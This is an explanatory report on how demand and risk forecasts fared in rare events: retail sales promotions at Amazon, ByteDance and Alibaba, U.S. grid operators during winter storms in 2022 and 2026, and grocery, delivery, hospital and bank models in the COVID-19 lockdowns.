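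### Three weeks ahead and 23 weeks ahead

Retailers must order much of the stock for a sale months ahead, so they need to forecast demand early. In *TAT* (Temporal-Aligned Transformer), Zhao, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Amazon, tested a model for this on weekly demand at a large online retailer. A transformer is a neural network built around attention.

TAT doesn't cut events out of the history. Its attention matches each week's demand with the holidays and promotions of the weeks on record, taking account of the kind of product, since a discount moves electronics more than household basics. A second attention step does the same for future weeks, matching a first draft of the forecast with the planned promotions. The last step rescales the result:

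final forecast = draft × (1 + c),

where a small network calculates c from the planned promotions. If the draft is 250 units and c is 0.2, the forecast becomes 300.

The team trained the models on four years of data and tested them on the following year, with roughly 300,000 product series in each of two regions. It made all forecasts on one date and scored them on two major yearly sales, Event A three weeks later and Event B 23 weeks later. The table compares TAT's error with MQT's.

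| Event | Region | Median forecast | 90% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3 weeks ahead | 1 | 8.5% lower | 18.7% lower |
| A, 3 weeks ahead | 2 | 0.6% lower | 9.2% lower |
| B, 23 weeks ahead | 1 | 3.1% lower | 4.9% lower |
| B, 23 weeks ahead | 2 | 2.8% lower | 3.1% higher |

Zhao and colleagues round the best results to 10% and 20%. In the abstract they claim up to 30%, which the results support only against weaker models than MQT. The new attention seems to matter, because removing it raised the 90% error for Event A by about 40%. TAT and MQT were about equally good when averaged over all weeks.

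The gain may have been so much smaller for Event B because B is a different kind of sale, or because 23 weeks is too far ahead for the promotion plan to help much. The test can't separate these explanations, because it contains each event only once and at one forecast distance. The team repeated the training three times, but this only measures how much results vary between training runs, not how much they would vary from one year's sale to another.

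TAT's paper doesn't mention any use in Amazon's operations. Amazon announced a new AI forecasting model for its supply chain in June 2025, according to Retail Technology's *Amazon announces AI innovations* (2025). Amazon says the model contributed to a 10% improvement in long-term national forecasts for deal events, and uses it in the United States, Canada, Mexico and Brazil. The announcement doesn't name the model or explain what the 10% measures, so it can't confirm the results for SPADE or TAT.

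*EventCast* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system from ByteDance that an online shopping platform has used since March 2025. Staff write campaign plans in ordinary text, which includes typos and rules about free shipping. A language model turns the plans for each date into a short summary, and a smaller network combines this with recent demand. With the summaries, the system forecast demand during events about as accurately four days ahead as one day ahead. The summaries reduced the average error in these periods, on a normalized scale, from 1.55 to 0.67 one day ahead and from 3.63 to 0.62 four days ahead.

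The reverse of carry-over also happens when a model has no event information. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* reports a test in which the pretrained model TimesFM forecast ordinary demand throughout the 2026 Spring Festival holiday. Its average percentage error was 263%, against 33% for a system that revised the forecast using knowledge of the holiday.

Hu and colleagues forecast only one to four days ahead because the platform often settles the details of a promotion shortly before it starts. That is enough time to schedule warehouse staff but not to order stock from a factory. They retrain each week on only the latest 13 months of data, which usually include a yearly event once.

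### Alibaba's search for similar sales

Alibaba's advertising system estimates the probability that a click on an ad on its Taobao site will lead to a purchase within three days, and uses this estimate to value the ad. During a sale, far more clicks lead to purchases. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in one year's June sale, the existing model predicted only a third of the purchases that followed.

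Even with daily updates, the model may not catch up during a sale, because a click without a purchase today may still lead to one tomorrow or the day after. By the time the team knows the true outcomes, the sale may be over. Models that correct for this delay assume that it stays stable, but sales events also change the delay.

Taobao held 33 promotions in 2022, covering about half the year, which gave it more past events to learn from than a forecaster of Thanksgiving orders has. The promotions follow a similar course, as shoppers hold off before the sale, buy heavily during it and then return to normal. Chan and colleagues therefore retrain the model on past sales that resemble the current one, a procedure they call Historical Data Reuse.

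The system describes every past day with a list of numbers. These include the purchase rates of the previous three days and the share of ads shown for categories that surge during sales events, such as cosmetics and baby products. The list also includes the ad shares for the first ten hours of the day itself. The system then finds the two past days whose lists are closest to today's. For the September sale of 2022, it picked days from the August and June sales, with purchase rates that were 82% and 84% of the September rate. The rate on an ordinary day in May was 58% of the September rate.

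Those rates are still too low, so the next step reweights the old examples. It assumes that buyers in one sale resemble buyers in another, and likewise for non-buyers, so that only the proportion of buyers differs. The weight of an example with outcome y is

w(y) = share of y in today's sale / share of y in the old sale.

If 4% of clicks led to a purchase in the old sale and 5% do today, each old click that led to a purchase gets a weight of 5/4 = 1.25, and each one that didn't gets a weight of 95/96 ≈ 0.99.

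Today's 5% isn't known yet, but the system can estimate it from the model's own predictions. Suppose the model gave a high score to 30% of the buyers and 2% of the non-buyers in the old sale, and gives a high score to 3.4% of today's clicks. If buyers and non-buyers haven't changed, today's purchase rate p satisfies

0.30 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p) = 0.034,

so p is 5%. The production version uses the same reasoning and pulls the estimate toward the old rate for stability. It relies on the first ten hours of the day, which means that the adjusted model isn't ready until about 11 in the morning.

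Chan and colleagues checked the assumption about buyers on a few combinations of user group and product category. One combination accounted for 0.36% of purchases in both the September sale and a sale the following March, but 0.09% on an ordinary day. Another accounted for 0.047% in the August sale and 0.058% in the September sale, so the shares match fairly well between sales, but not exactly.

The last step is the retraining, and here the obvious method fails. These models overfit as soon as they see the same data twice, and the main model has already trained on the old sales. The team therefore added a small block on top of it, which adjusts the ordinary-day probability p for each click:

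sale probability = p + v × (1 − p) − u × p.

Here v is the chance that the sale turns a non-purchase into a purchase, and u is the chance that it turns a purchase into a non-purchase. The block learns u and v from past sales events at a normal pace, while the main model changes a hundred times more slowly.

The offline test used the September sale. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random purchase above a random non-purchase.

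| Version | AUC | Predicted purchases / actual purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 0.793 | 0.47 |
| With a column marking promotions | 0.801 | 0.48 |
| Retrained directly on the old sales | 0.779 | 0.72 |
| Full method without the reweighting | 0.874 | 0.80 |
| Full method without the added block | 0.771 | 0.86 |
| Full method | 0.875 | 0.99 |

The block improved the ranking, and the reweighting mostly corrected the level. A column marking promotions hardly helped, although similar columns helped several of the holiday models. Chan and colleagues suspect that daily updates between sales erased what the model had learned about the column.

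They then compared the new method with the old one on live traffic during Double 11, Alibaba's November sale, in 2022. The new method raised the purchase rate by 16%, revenue per thousand ads shown by 9% and advertisers' return by 11%. These gains are large for an established ad system, but they come from one sale and have no error margins. If both versions drew on the same advertisers' budgets, part of the gain may have come from money the old version would otherwise have spent. DoorDash's test had a similar problem, since drivers could have moved between test areas.

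The predicted number of purchases was much less accurate than in September. On 31 October, during the run of sales, the old model's predictions for five clothing and shoe categories were between 5% and 15% of the actual number of purchases. The new model's were 70% to 74%, which is much better but worse than a manager would have expected from the ratio of 0.99 in the offline test.

*COTTI* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test, which compared several methods on the 2025 Double 11 sale at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site. Historical Data Reuse raised the AUC only from 0.790 to 0.800, and a simple promotion column raised it to 0.798. The existing model already predicted 93% of actual purchases, so there was much less to correct. Firms evidently gain more from reusing data from old sales when their current model performs badly.

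Fliggy used Historical Data Reuse in its live system until December 2025, when it switched to COTTI after a ten-day trial in which the purchase rate was 3.1% higher with COTTI. COTTI gives less weight to sale purchases that don't fit a customer's history, and raises predicted probabilities around the announced peak of the sale. It ranked purchases in categories new to the customer slightly worse than a version without the reweighting. Huang and colleagues list the missing error margins and the unreported split of traffic among the limits of their evidence.

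### What other firms would need

SPADE needs a complete calendar of past and future events. If a seller starts a deal that nobody enters in the calendar, the mask doesn't remove it, and the spike stays in the baseline. The same would happen with a lockdown. Wolff and colleagues leave automatic event detection to future work. They trained it on 320 graphics processors, and a full run took about 20 hours, though a firm with a few thousand products would need far less. TAT needs promotion plans up to half a year ahead, and the ByteDance example suggests that many firms won't have decided them by then.

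Alibaba's method needs frequent sales and a lot of purchases. Its dataset had about 40 million clicks and 600,000 purchases a day. A shop with one big sale a year would have to retrain on data at least a year old, from when many of the products and ads were different. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a more modest approach, with models that train only on relevant past sales events and a rule that a larger discount can never lower the demand forecast. Without the rule, the models would have to learn this relationship from a handful of sales.

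Outsiders can't check most of the results in this section because the data are private. Amazon also scales its figures to another model, so readers can't tell whether the typical error on Black Friday is 10% or 60%, and a retailer can't compare the figures with its own. Wolff and colleagues didn't test SPADE against the simpler alternative of cleaning the history by hand and adding a separate uplift.

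The gains tend to look smaller on public data. Yang and colleagues used a language model at Alibaba to adjust forecasts for events. On the company's own data, the adjustments lowered the forecast error (wMAPE) by 1.25 percentage points for products sensitive to the biggest sales events and by 3.29 points for those sensitive to holidays. On M5, a public dataset of Walmart sales, they lowered it by 0.47 points. Applying the adjustments indiscriminately in quiet weeks raised the error by 1.68 points.

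*Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) reports a broader comparison on public records from four retailers. One of the models tested was a new kind of neural network that carries an estimate of each product's condition forward under the planned prices and promotions. In weeks with price cuts, ordinary boosted decision trees beat it in all six product categories from Dominick's, an American grocery chain. The comparison didn't include SPADE or TAT, but MQCNN and MQT both have open-source versions, so anyone could add SPADE's mask to them and test it on the same records, using real promotions instead of artificial peaks.

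## Electricity demand in the cold of December 2022 and January 2026

Grid operators have little storage and must match supply to demand second by second, although many power stations need hours or days to start. Every day, operators forecast demand for each hour of the next day and book enough generators to meet it, plus a reserve. If the forecast is too low, slow-starting plants may not be running in time. Operators then have to use expensive fast-starting ones, ask customers to cut back or, as a last resort, cut off power to some customers. If the forecast is too high, customers pay for plants they didn't need.

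Day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand are very accurate in ordinary weather. Many operators aim for an error of about 3% or less, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a report by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The report counts five cold spells in 11 years in which failing power stations endangered the grid. These hit different regions, so a single operator's records contain fewer of them.

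PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. It forecast too little electricity demand for the cold spell of December 2022 and too much for the one in January 2026.

### Two low forecasts in December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott reached PJM's territory on Friday, 23 December 2022. According to S&P Global (2023), the temperature fell by 29°F in 12 hours in some areas, exceeding the previous PJM record, a drop of 22°F in 2014.

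PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes how PJM forecasts demand. PJM starts with predictions from three weather companies for 28 weather stations and gives more weight to the companies with better records. Several models convert the weather, the weekday and the holiday calendar into demand forecasts, and PJM takes a weighted average of these too. Staff then adjust the result for each model's known biases and agree on a final figure with the control room.

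The models were trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which contained no example of the conditions on 24 December 2022. None of the three winters in that period had cold as severe as Elliott's. The data included three Christmases, two of them during the pandemic, but no Christmas Eve on a Saturday, which had last happened in 2016.

A model can learn the effect of a holiday from mild Christmases and the effect of cold from working days in January, and then add the two. This assumes that a holiday lowers demand by as much in severe cold as in mild weather. That may be wrong, because an empty office still needs enough heat to keep its pipes from freezing, while the people who normally work there are heating their homes. Measuring the difference would require data from very cold Christmases.

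Temperatures outside the range of the training data cause errors even without a holiday. A decision tree, for example, forecasts the same demand at every temperature below the coldest in its data. If each degree below that point adds 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of heating demand, the forecast for a storm 5°F colder will be 5 GW too low.

### How staff changed the forecasts

PJM's staff knew the cold was coming and adjusted the forecasts by hand. On 22 December they raised the next day's forecast peak from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW. The actual peak was 136,010 MW, so the change removed only about a fifth of the error.

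The next change made the forecast worse. When the team prepared its forecast for 24 December, demand on the 23rd was running below the forecast. The team attributed this to the holiday and expected the effect to last into the next day, so it lowered the peak for the 24th from 124,000 MW in the preliminary forecast to 121,723 MW in the final one.

| Day | Earlier forecast | Final forecast | Actual peak | Error of earlier forecast | Error of final forecast |
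|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 124,600 MW | 126,968 MW | 136,010 MW | 11,410 MW (8.4%) | 9,042 MW (6.6%) |
| 24 December | 124,000 MW | 121,723 MW | 131,113 MW | 7,113 MW (5.4%) | 9,390 MW (7.2%) |

Another possible explanation for the low demand early on the 23rd was that the cold front had not yet crossed the region. Demand rose throughout the day, from about 88,000 MW at 5 a.m. to 115,000 MW at 1 p.m. and 133,000 MW at 10 p.m. PJM must publish the next day's forecast by 1 p.m., so the team couldn't wait until evening to find out which explanation was right.

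The team also had reason to think the holiday contributed to the forecast error. Its forecasts for the Christmas period had tended to be too high in earlier years, and it had strengthened its procedures to correct for that. But it had based this correction on a few Christmases without such a sudden freeze. At about 3 a.m. on 24 December, demand was 121,487 MW, almost as high as the peak PJM had forecast for the entire day.

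PJM still avoided blackouts. It had begun 23 December with about 158,000 MW of capacity, about 31,000 MW more than the forecast peak, and could have absorbed a forecast error of 9,000 MW if its power stations had worked. But about 47,000 MW was unavailable on the morning of the 24th, five times the forecast error. A better forecast might have helped a little, because operators considered using about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants on the evening of the 23rd, when it was too late to call on them.

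### Errors at other grid operators

Most of the affected operators also underestimated demand. According to Power Magazine's *FERC, NERC Reveal Disturbing Details from Winter Storm Elliott Inquiry* (2023), FERC and NERC staff found that one operator's day-ahead forecast was 11.6% too low for 23 December and that two operators' forecasts were as much as 5% too low for 24 December. The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with PJM's own data, which show a 7% error for that day. Operators in the Southeast had to cut off a total of more than 5,400 MW of demand. FERC describes this as the largest controlled power cut in the history of the eastern grid and attributes the shortage mainly to power station failures.

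The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South, forecast a peak of 100,033 MW for 23 December 2022. Demand reached 105,916 MW, so the forecast was about 5.5% too low. A MISO spokesperson told S&P Global that no December day in its historical data was nearly as cold as the 23rd was expected to be. Data from cold January days could have helped MISO estimate heating demand, but not how such cold would affect total demand in the week of Christmas.

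New England's operator forecast the peak almost exactly. Its spokesperson couldn't give a specific reason, but suggested that the region relies less on electric heating and that its temperatures may have been closer to normal, which would have given the models more comparable days. This fits the explanation that the other operators had too few examples, though it is only one case.

### A holiday counted twice in Texas

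The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had a software problem in addition to the cold weather. On 21 December 2022 it forecast a peak of 67,775 MW for the next day, but demand reached 73,658 MW, so the forecast was 8% too low. ERCOT (2023) explains that a recent upgrade had changed how its software handled holidays, and that the models subtracted the usual holiday drop in demand twice. If a holiday lowers demand by 5%, the forecast for a 70,000 MW day should be 66,500 MW, but subtracting the drop twice gives 63,175 MW.

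The resulting forecasts for 23 and 24 December were so obviously low that ERCOT switched to backup models from outside vendors, whose forecasts were better but still too low. The cold front also reached the major cities several hours earlier than forecast, and temperatures fell more sharply than expected. The 8% error could therefore have come from the software, the backup models, the weather forecast or a combination, and ERCOT doesn't say how much each contributed.

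Itron, which supplied the upgrade, rejected the criticism. "This was not an issue with the software," its director of forecasting solutions, Frank Monforte, told S&P Global. He said ERCOT had used other forecasts during the storm because it hadn't had a chance to test the new features thoroughly. An ERCOT forecaster, Calvin Opheim, said the backup system relied on a single weather provider and made larger errors than Itron's models would have made if ERCOT had been able to use them.

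Both accounts suggest that ERCOT had too little time to test the upgrade. It went live on 6 December, after Thanksgiving, so Christmas was its first big holiday. A mistake in handling holidays has no effect on ordinary days, so it could easily go unnoticed for weeks. A backtest on the previous Christmas would probably have revealed it. Texas had enough spare capacity this time, and its operating reserves never fell below 4,052 MW, well above the 2,300 MW at which ERCOT declares an emergency.

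### A longer history for PJM

After Elliott, PJM reviewed and strengthened its forecasting staff and extended the weather forecasts it uses from seven days ahead to 15, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024). It also introduced a procedure for identifying when extreme weather might cause a large forecast error and adjusting the forecast.

PJM's most important change for rare events was to run another demand model alongside those trained on three years of data. Its long-term planners already had this model, which uses a longer history and a different method. The longer history includes more cold spells, but older data can be misleading because the relation between temperature and demand changes. PJM mentions solar panels, data centers and new appliances as causes. If the models' forecasts disagree, the staff know that the next day is unusually uncertain, but they still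 have to decide which model to trust.

### Too much demand in January 2026

On 22 January 2026, PJM forecast demand of 147,347 MW for the morning of 27 January. This would have broken its winter record of about 144,000 MW, set a year earlier. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) reports that demand during Winter Storm Fern and the cold that followed peaked at 140,049 MW, on 29 January. Demand forecasts in Texas were also too high during this cold spell.

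PJM made this forecast five days ahead. Errors are usually larger at that range than a day ahead, but PJM had to act on the forecast. Gas-fired power stations had to arrange their weekend fuel in advance, and by 9 a.m. on Friday, 23 January, PJM had to choose which units to run for the period until Tuesday morning.

The demand forecast was consistent with the weather expected at the time. PJM started from the 144 GW record and added about 2 GW for growth in demand since then. It added another 2 GW because forecasters expected 27 January to be about 2°F colder than the record day, after allowing for wind. The temperature was 6°F higher than forecast.

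To separate the weather error from the demand model's own error, an operator can run the model again with the weather that actually occurred. With D for the model's demand forecast, the total error is

[D(forecast weather) − D(actual weather)] + [D(actual weather) − actual demand].

The first bracket is the error that came from the weather forecast, and the second is the remaining error. PJM's estimate of 2 GW for 2°F implies that each degree changes demand by about 1 GW, so forecast temperatures that were 6°F too low would have raised the demand forecast by about 6 GW. Without that error, the demand forecast would have been about 141.3 GW. Demand on 27 January can't have been higher than the 140.0 GW peak for the whole event, so at least 1.3 GW of the error remains unexplained. The calculation is rough because the effect of one degree varies with the temperature and the time of day, but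 it suggests that most of the error came from the weather forecast.

Closed schools and government offices probably explain part of the rest. Schools announced closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., long after PJM's 1 p.m. deadline and only hours before the morning peak. Nobody collects the announcements in one place, and their effect in megawatts is hard to estimate. PJM says remote work makes closures more common. The company could estimate the chance of closures from the snow forecast, but it would need past examples to learn how much they reduce demand on a very cold day.

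The weather forecasts remained too cold throughout the week, even a day ahead. Better weather models, including those built with AI, would reduce this kind of error, but they would not have fixed the double-counted holiday in Texas or given PJM's models an example of severe cold at Christmas. January 2026 is also a poor test of whether PJM's improvements after Elliott worked, because the temperatures fed into the demand models were wrong.

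### What the caution cost

PJM paid generators $805 million in uplift over the ten days from 24 January to 2 February. Uplift makes up the difference when a power station follows the operator's instructions but doesn't earn enough from the market to cover its costs. The high forecast may not explain the whole sum, because *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026) gives other reasons for booking plants early. Romero Luna works for PJM's independent market monitor, which doesn't divide the sum between forecast error and other causes.

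PJM wasn't sure that gas would be available, and plants with about 9,000 MW of capacity couldn't start reliably between 10°F and 20°F. Keeping such plants running can make sense even with a perfect demand forecast. The market monitor mainly blames the rules, which let companies collect payments for reliable capacity even if their plants take 48 hours to start or can't start below 10°F.

Romero Luna credits PJM's conservative approach with reducing outages caused by fuel problems, which fell from about 9,500 MW at the worst point of Elliott to 1,600 MW at the worst point of Fern. Gas producers had also prepared better for winter. Gas production in the Northeast fell by about 5% in January 2026, compared with 30% during Elliott.

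Operators can build this caution into a quantile forecast. If being 1 MW short costs 19 times as much as having 1 MW too many, planning for the 95% level costs least, because 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. Operators can then use the median forecast as their best estimate and the 95% level to decide how much capacity to book. If staff instead add a margin to the best estimate, others may not know it is there and add their own.

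Texas took a similar approach to wind power in December 2022. ERCOT normally uses the middle forecast, but its meteorologists worried that this would be too high during the storm, so they switched to a lower forecast that wind output should exceed four times out of five. The lower forecast turned out to be too low, but the middle one would have been slightly too high for the evening peak on 22 December.

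### A low monthly error with four bad days

*System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives PJM's average forecast error for January 2026 as 1.73% over all hours and 1.87% at the daily peak. Despite these low averages, PJM's forecast missed the peak by more than 3% on four days.

| Day | Direction | Average error over the day | Error at peak | PJM's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Too low | 1.74% | 3.56% | Colder than forecast |
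| 20 January | Too high | 2.01% | 4.07% | Low demand after a holiday |
| 27 January | Too high | 4.59% | 7.65% | Much warmer than forecast |
| 28 January | Too high | 4.24% | 5.41% | Much warmer than forecast |

If the monthly peak error is a simple average of 31 days, these four days account for 36% of the total error, and the other 27 had an average error of about 1.4%. The ordinary days kept the average low, as they did with DoorDash's Christmas error.

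From 1 to 23 December 2022, PJM's error in forecasting daily peak demand exceeded its 3% target only once, according to FERC. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who previously worked for FERC and the Texas utility regulator, told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on days with extreme demand gives misleading results. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) explains why. If testers select days by their outcome, they ignore every false alarm, so the best strategy is to predict an extreme every time.

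PJM's two storms show how this could happen. A rule based only on Elliott might add 9,000 MW to every forecast for severe cold. It would have predicted the peaks on 23 and 24 December to within 42 MW and 390 MW, respectively. But it would have raised the forecast for 27 January 2026 to about 156,000 MW, some 16,000 MW above the highest demand of the whole event. A test restricted to days that broke demand records would not reveal this error, because 27 January didn't break the record.

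The choice of score can change which forecaster ranks best. Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator issues cold alerts on 20 days. Demand reaches 140 GW on four of them and 125 GW on the other 16, and nobody can tell in advance which days will be extreme. A careful forecaster gives a 20% chance of 140 GW and an 80% chance of 125 GW every time, for an average forecast of 128 GW. A second always predicts 140 GW, and a third always predicts 125 GW.

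| Forecaster | Average error, 4 extreme days | Average error, all 20 days | Probability score, 4 extreme days | Probability score, all 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a 20% chance | 12 GW | 4.8 GW | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Always predicts an extreme | 0 GW | 12 GW | 0 | 0.80 |
| Never predicts an extreme | 15 GW | 3 GW | 1 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who always predicts an extreme has a perfect record when only extreme days are counted. The forecaster who never predicts one has the lowest average error over all days. The careful forecaster does best only on the probability score over all days. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability of an extreme and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better.

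This score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best result on average by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true probability of an extreme is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²,

which is lowest when p equals q. If the testers keep only the extreme days, just (1 − p)² remains. That is lowest when p is 1, whatever the true probability.

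A single probability doesn't distinguish a forecast of 136 GW from one of 150 GW. Lerch and colleagues discuss weighted scores that cover the whole range of possible demand but give more weight to the tail. One of them, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, is

score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − I(y ≤ z))² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that demand will be z or less, y is the actual demand, and I is 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the probability scores for every level of demand z, each weighted by w(z). An operator concerned about demand above 135 GW can set w to 1 above that level and 0 below it.

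In the example, the careful forecaster then has an average score of 0.8 GW over all 20 days, the one who always predicts an extreme has 4 GW, and the one who never does has 1 GW. Ordinary days still count, because a forecaster who gave a high probability of demand above 135 GW gets a worse score when demand stays at 125 GW. The score remains proper because the weights depend on the level of demand in the question, not on what happened that day.

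A simpler safeguard is to choose the test days by something known in advance, such as whether PJM issued a cold weather alert, and to count all of those days whether or not demand was extreme. Such a test would include the low forecasts for Elliott as well as the high ones for January 2026.

Neither method makes up for the small number of extreme days. Suppose another forecaster in the example had given a 30% chance of an extreme every time. That forecaster's probability score over the 20 days would be 0.17, slightly worse than the 0.16 of the forecaster who said 20%. With five extreme days instead of four, the two would tie at 0.19, and with six the forecaster who said 30% would score better.

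## Grocery, hospital and electricity models in the first COVID-19 lockdowns

PJM's forecasters had seen other cold spells and Christmases, but in March 2020 companies and hospitals had to predict behavior under lockdown from data that contained no lockdowns. Some had a usable fix within weeks. Lockdowns later returned in a different form, and when they ended, forecasters had to decide how to handle a very unusual year in their training data.

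Many firms first responded by using less machine learning. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined*, companies paused their demand models and relied on moving averages or on what they had shipped the day before. One manager said the automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". A consumer goods company used the models it had built for hurricanes, presumably because people also stock up before a storm.

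### Ten days of data at Instacart

Instacart delivers groceries from stores it doesn't own, so it has to predict whether an item will be on the shelf when its shopper gets there. The model is trained on shoppers' records of whether they found each item. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the accuracy of these predictions, by the company's own measure, fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March, as customers emptied the shelves of toilet paper, hand sanitizer and eggs.

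Instacart cut the model's training data from several weeks of reports to ten days at most. It also adjusted the model's settings and updated its predictions for hundreds of millions of items every hour instead of every three hours. By early June the measure had recovered to about 85%. The company made these changes together, and panic buying had probably eased by then, so it's unclear how much the shorter window contributed.

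A short window reduces the error from outdated data but increases the error from chance. Suppose shoppers look for an item in one store four times a day, and ten days ago the chance of finding it dropped from 95% to 60%. Six weeks of reports give an average of 87%, which is 27 points too high. The last ten days give about 60%, but they contain only 40 reports, so the typical chance error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.08, or 8 points.

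Using only ten days of data makes sense while shelves are emptying, even though it adds noise. Once availability settles down, the six-week average is just as up to date and half as noisy. Instacart's model reduces the noise by combining reports on many items and stores, but ten days of data still include at most two Saturdays and nothing from last Thanksgiving.

Of the later changes Instacart describes in *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, the most useful for a sudden crisis is a set of adjustable thresholds. Suppose the app offers every item that the model gives at least a 70% chance of being in stock. The model, still trained on calmer weeks, gives 80% to an item that shoppers now find only 60% of the time. Raising the threshold to 90% hides that item immediately, without retraining. It also hides some items that are in stock, so the company can set different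 thresholds for each retailer, location and product category, and lower them once the model's predictions reflect the new conditions.

Instacart also began using shoppers' latest reports in real time. As a fallback, it added "low stock" labels and a button for requesting scarce items, which let customers decide whether to risk ordering something that might be out of stock. The company says that floods in New York and shortages of baby formula later caused smaller versions of the same problem, but it doesn't report how much the thresholds helped in those cases.

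### A year of data at DoorDash

DoorDash did the opposite and lengthened its training window. Its model forecasts a chosen percentile of orders, rather than the average, for each region and half hour. When restaurants closed their dining rooms, the forecasts became far too low. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) describes how the company rebuilt the model that summer. Training on a full year of data instead of eight weeks made the forecasts significantly better, even though most of the data came from before the pandemic or from its chaotic early weeks.

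The team had expected old data to hurt performance. It tried removing some of the examples from before the pandemic and, separately, some from the pandemic's first weeks. Neither change helped, and some versions performed worse.

The two companies' models probably took in new information in different ways. DoorDash's model uses recent order counts as inputs, such as the count from 14 days earlier. When orders rise, these inputs rise too, so the forecast can rise even if many of the training examples are old. Instacart seems to have added real-time reports only later, and until then it relied more on retraining. Demand for restaurant meals also has strong daily and weekly patterns, which a year of data shows much better than ten days.

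But using recent orders as inputs also caused a problem. Cai compared a model trained on pandemic data with one trained on earlier data and found that past orders pushed the pandemic model's forecasts higher. That model had learned from months of rapid growth that new orders usually exceed past orders by a wide margin, which stops being true when growth slows. The team tried removing some of these inputs but kept them because the forecasts got worse without them.

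Over a three-week test, the new model stayed within the company's target range 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old one. The longer history was only one of several changes. The team also replaced the date with the day of the week and the clock time with the distance from mealtimes, and aimed the model at the middle of the target range instead of the top. Cai's test came after demand had become more predictable, so the 95% doesn't show how the new model would have performed in March.

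### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Hospitals had no time to build new models when their patients changed. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, scores patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

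Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the number of alerts had risen. They used scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 and lined up the hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
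|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from changes in the condition of existing ones.

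Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were correct. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) concludes that the model could no longer separate sicker patients from healthier ones. The number of alerts can't establish this, because a model can produce more alerts and be right more often when a disease becomes more common.

The model evaluated in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* caught 62% of sepsis cases and gave false alerts for 12.4% of patients without sepsis. Only 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis, so there were about six false alerts for every true one. If sepsis became three times as common and nothing else changed, the share of patients with an alert would rise from 14% to 17%, and there would be fewer than two false alerts for every true one.

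Many COVID-19 patients did have sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found that the virus caused sepsis in 28.2% of hospital stays with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, and a correct alert is of little use if the response doesn't suit the patient or staff have no time to act on it. Pausing the alerts was therefore defensible even if most were correct, as long as staff were already watching these patients closely.

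Other hospital models erred in the opposite direction. New America's article, by two hospital researchers, reports that a model for finding the sickest cancer patients became 30% less likely to identify them correctly. The researchers suggest that patients who stayed away from clinics left fewer records, so the model rated them as healthier. Missed alerts are harder to notice than a flood of alerts, which interrupts nurses and which they notice within days.

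### What banks reported

Wong and colleagues counted alerts, while the Bank of England surveyed banks in August 2020. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that about 35% of the 26 banks surveyed said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew think the likely reason is the sharp change in conditions such as unemployment and mortgage payment holidays, which forced banks to recalibrate their models.

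The banks held about 88% of all UK bank assets, so the survey covered most of the industry. But 35% of the 26 banks is only nine, and the survey counted each bank equally, whatever its size. Respondents could describe the effect as small or large, but they gave no error rates and didn't have to identify the affected models. Bholat and colleagues say the answers don't show how much the problem mattered to a bank's finances.

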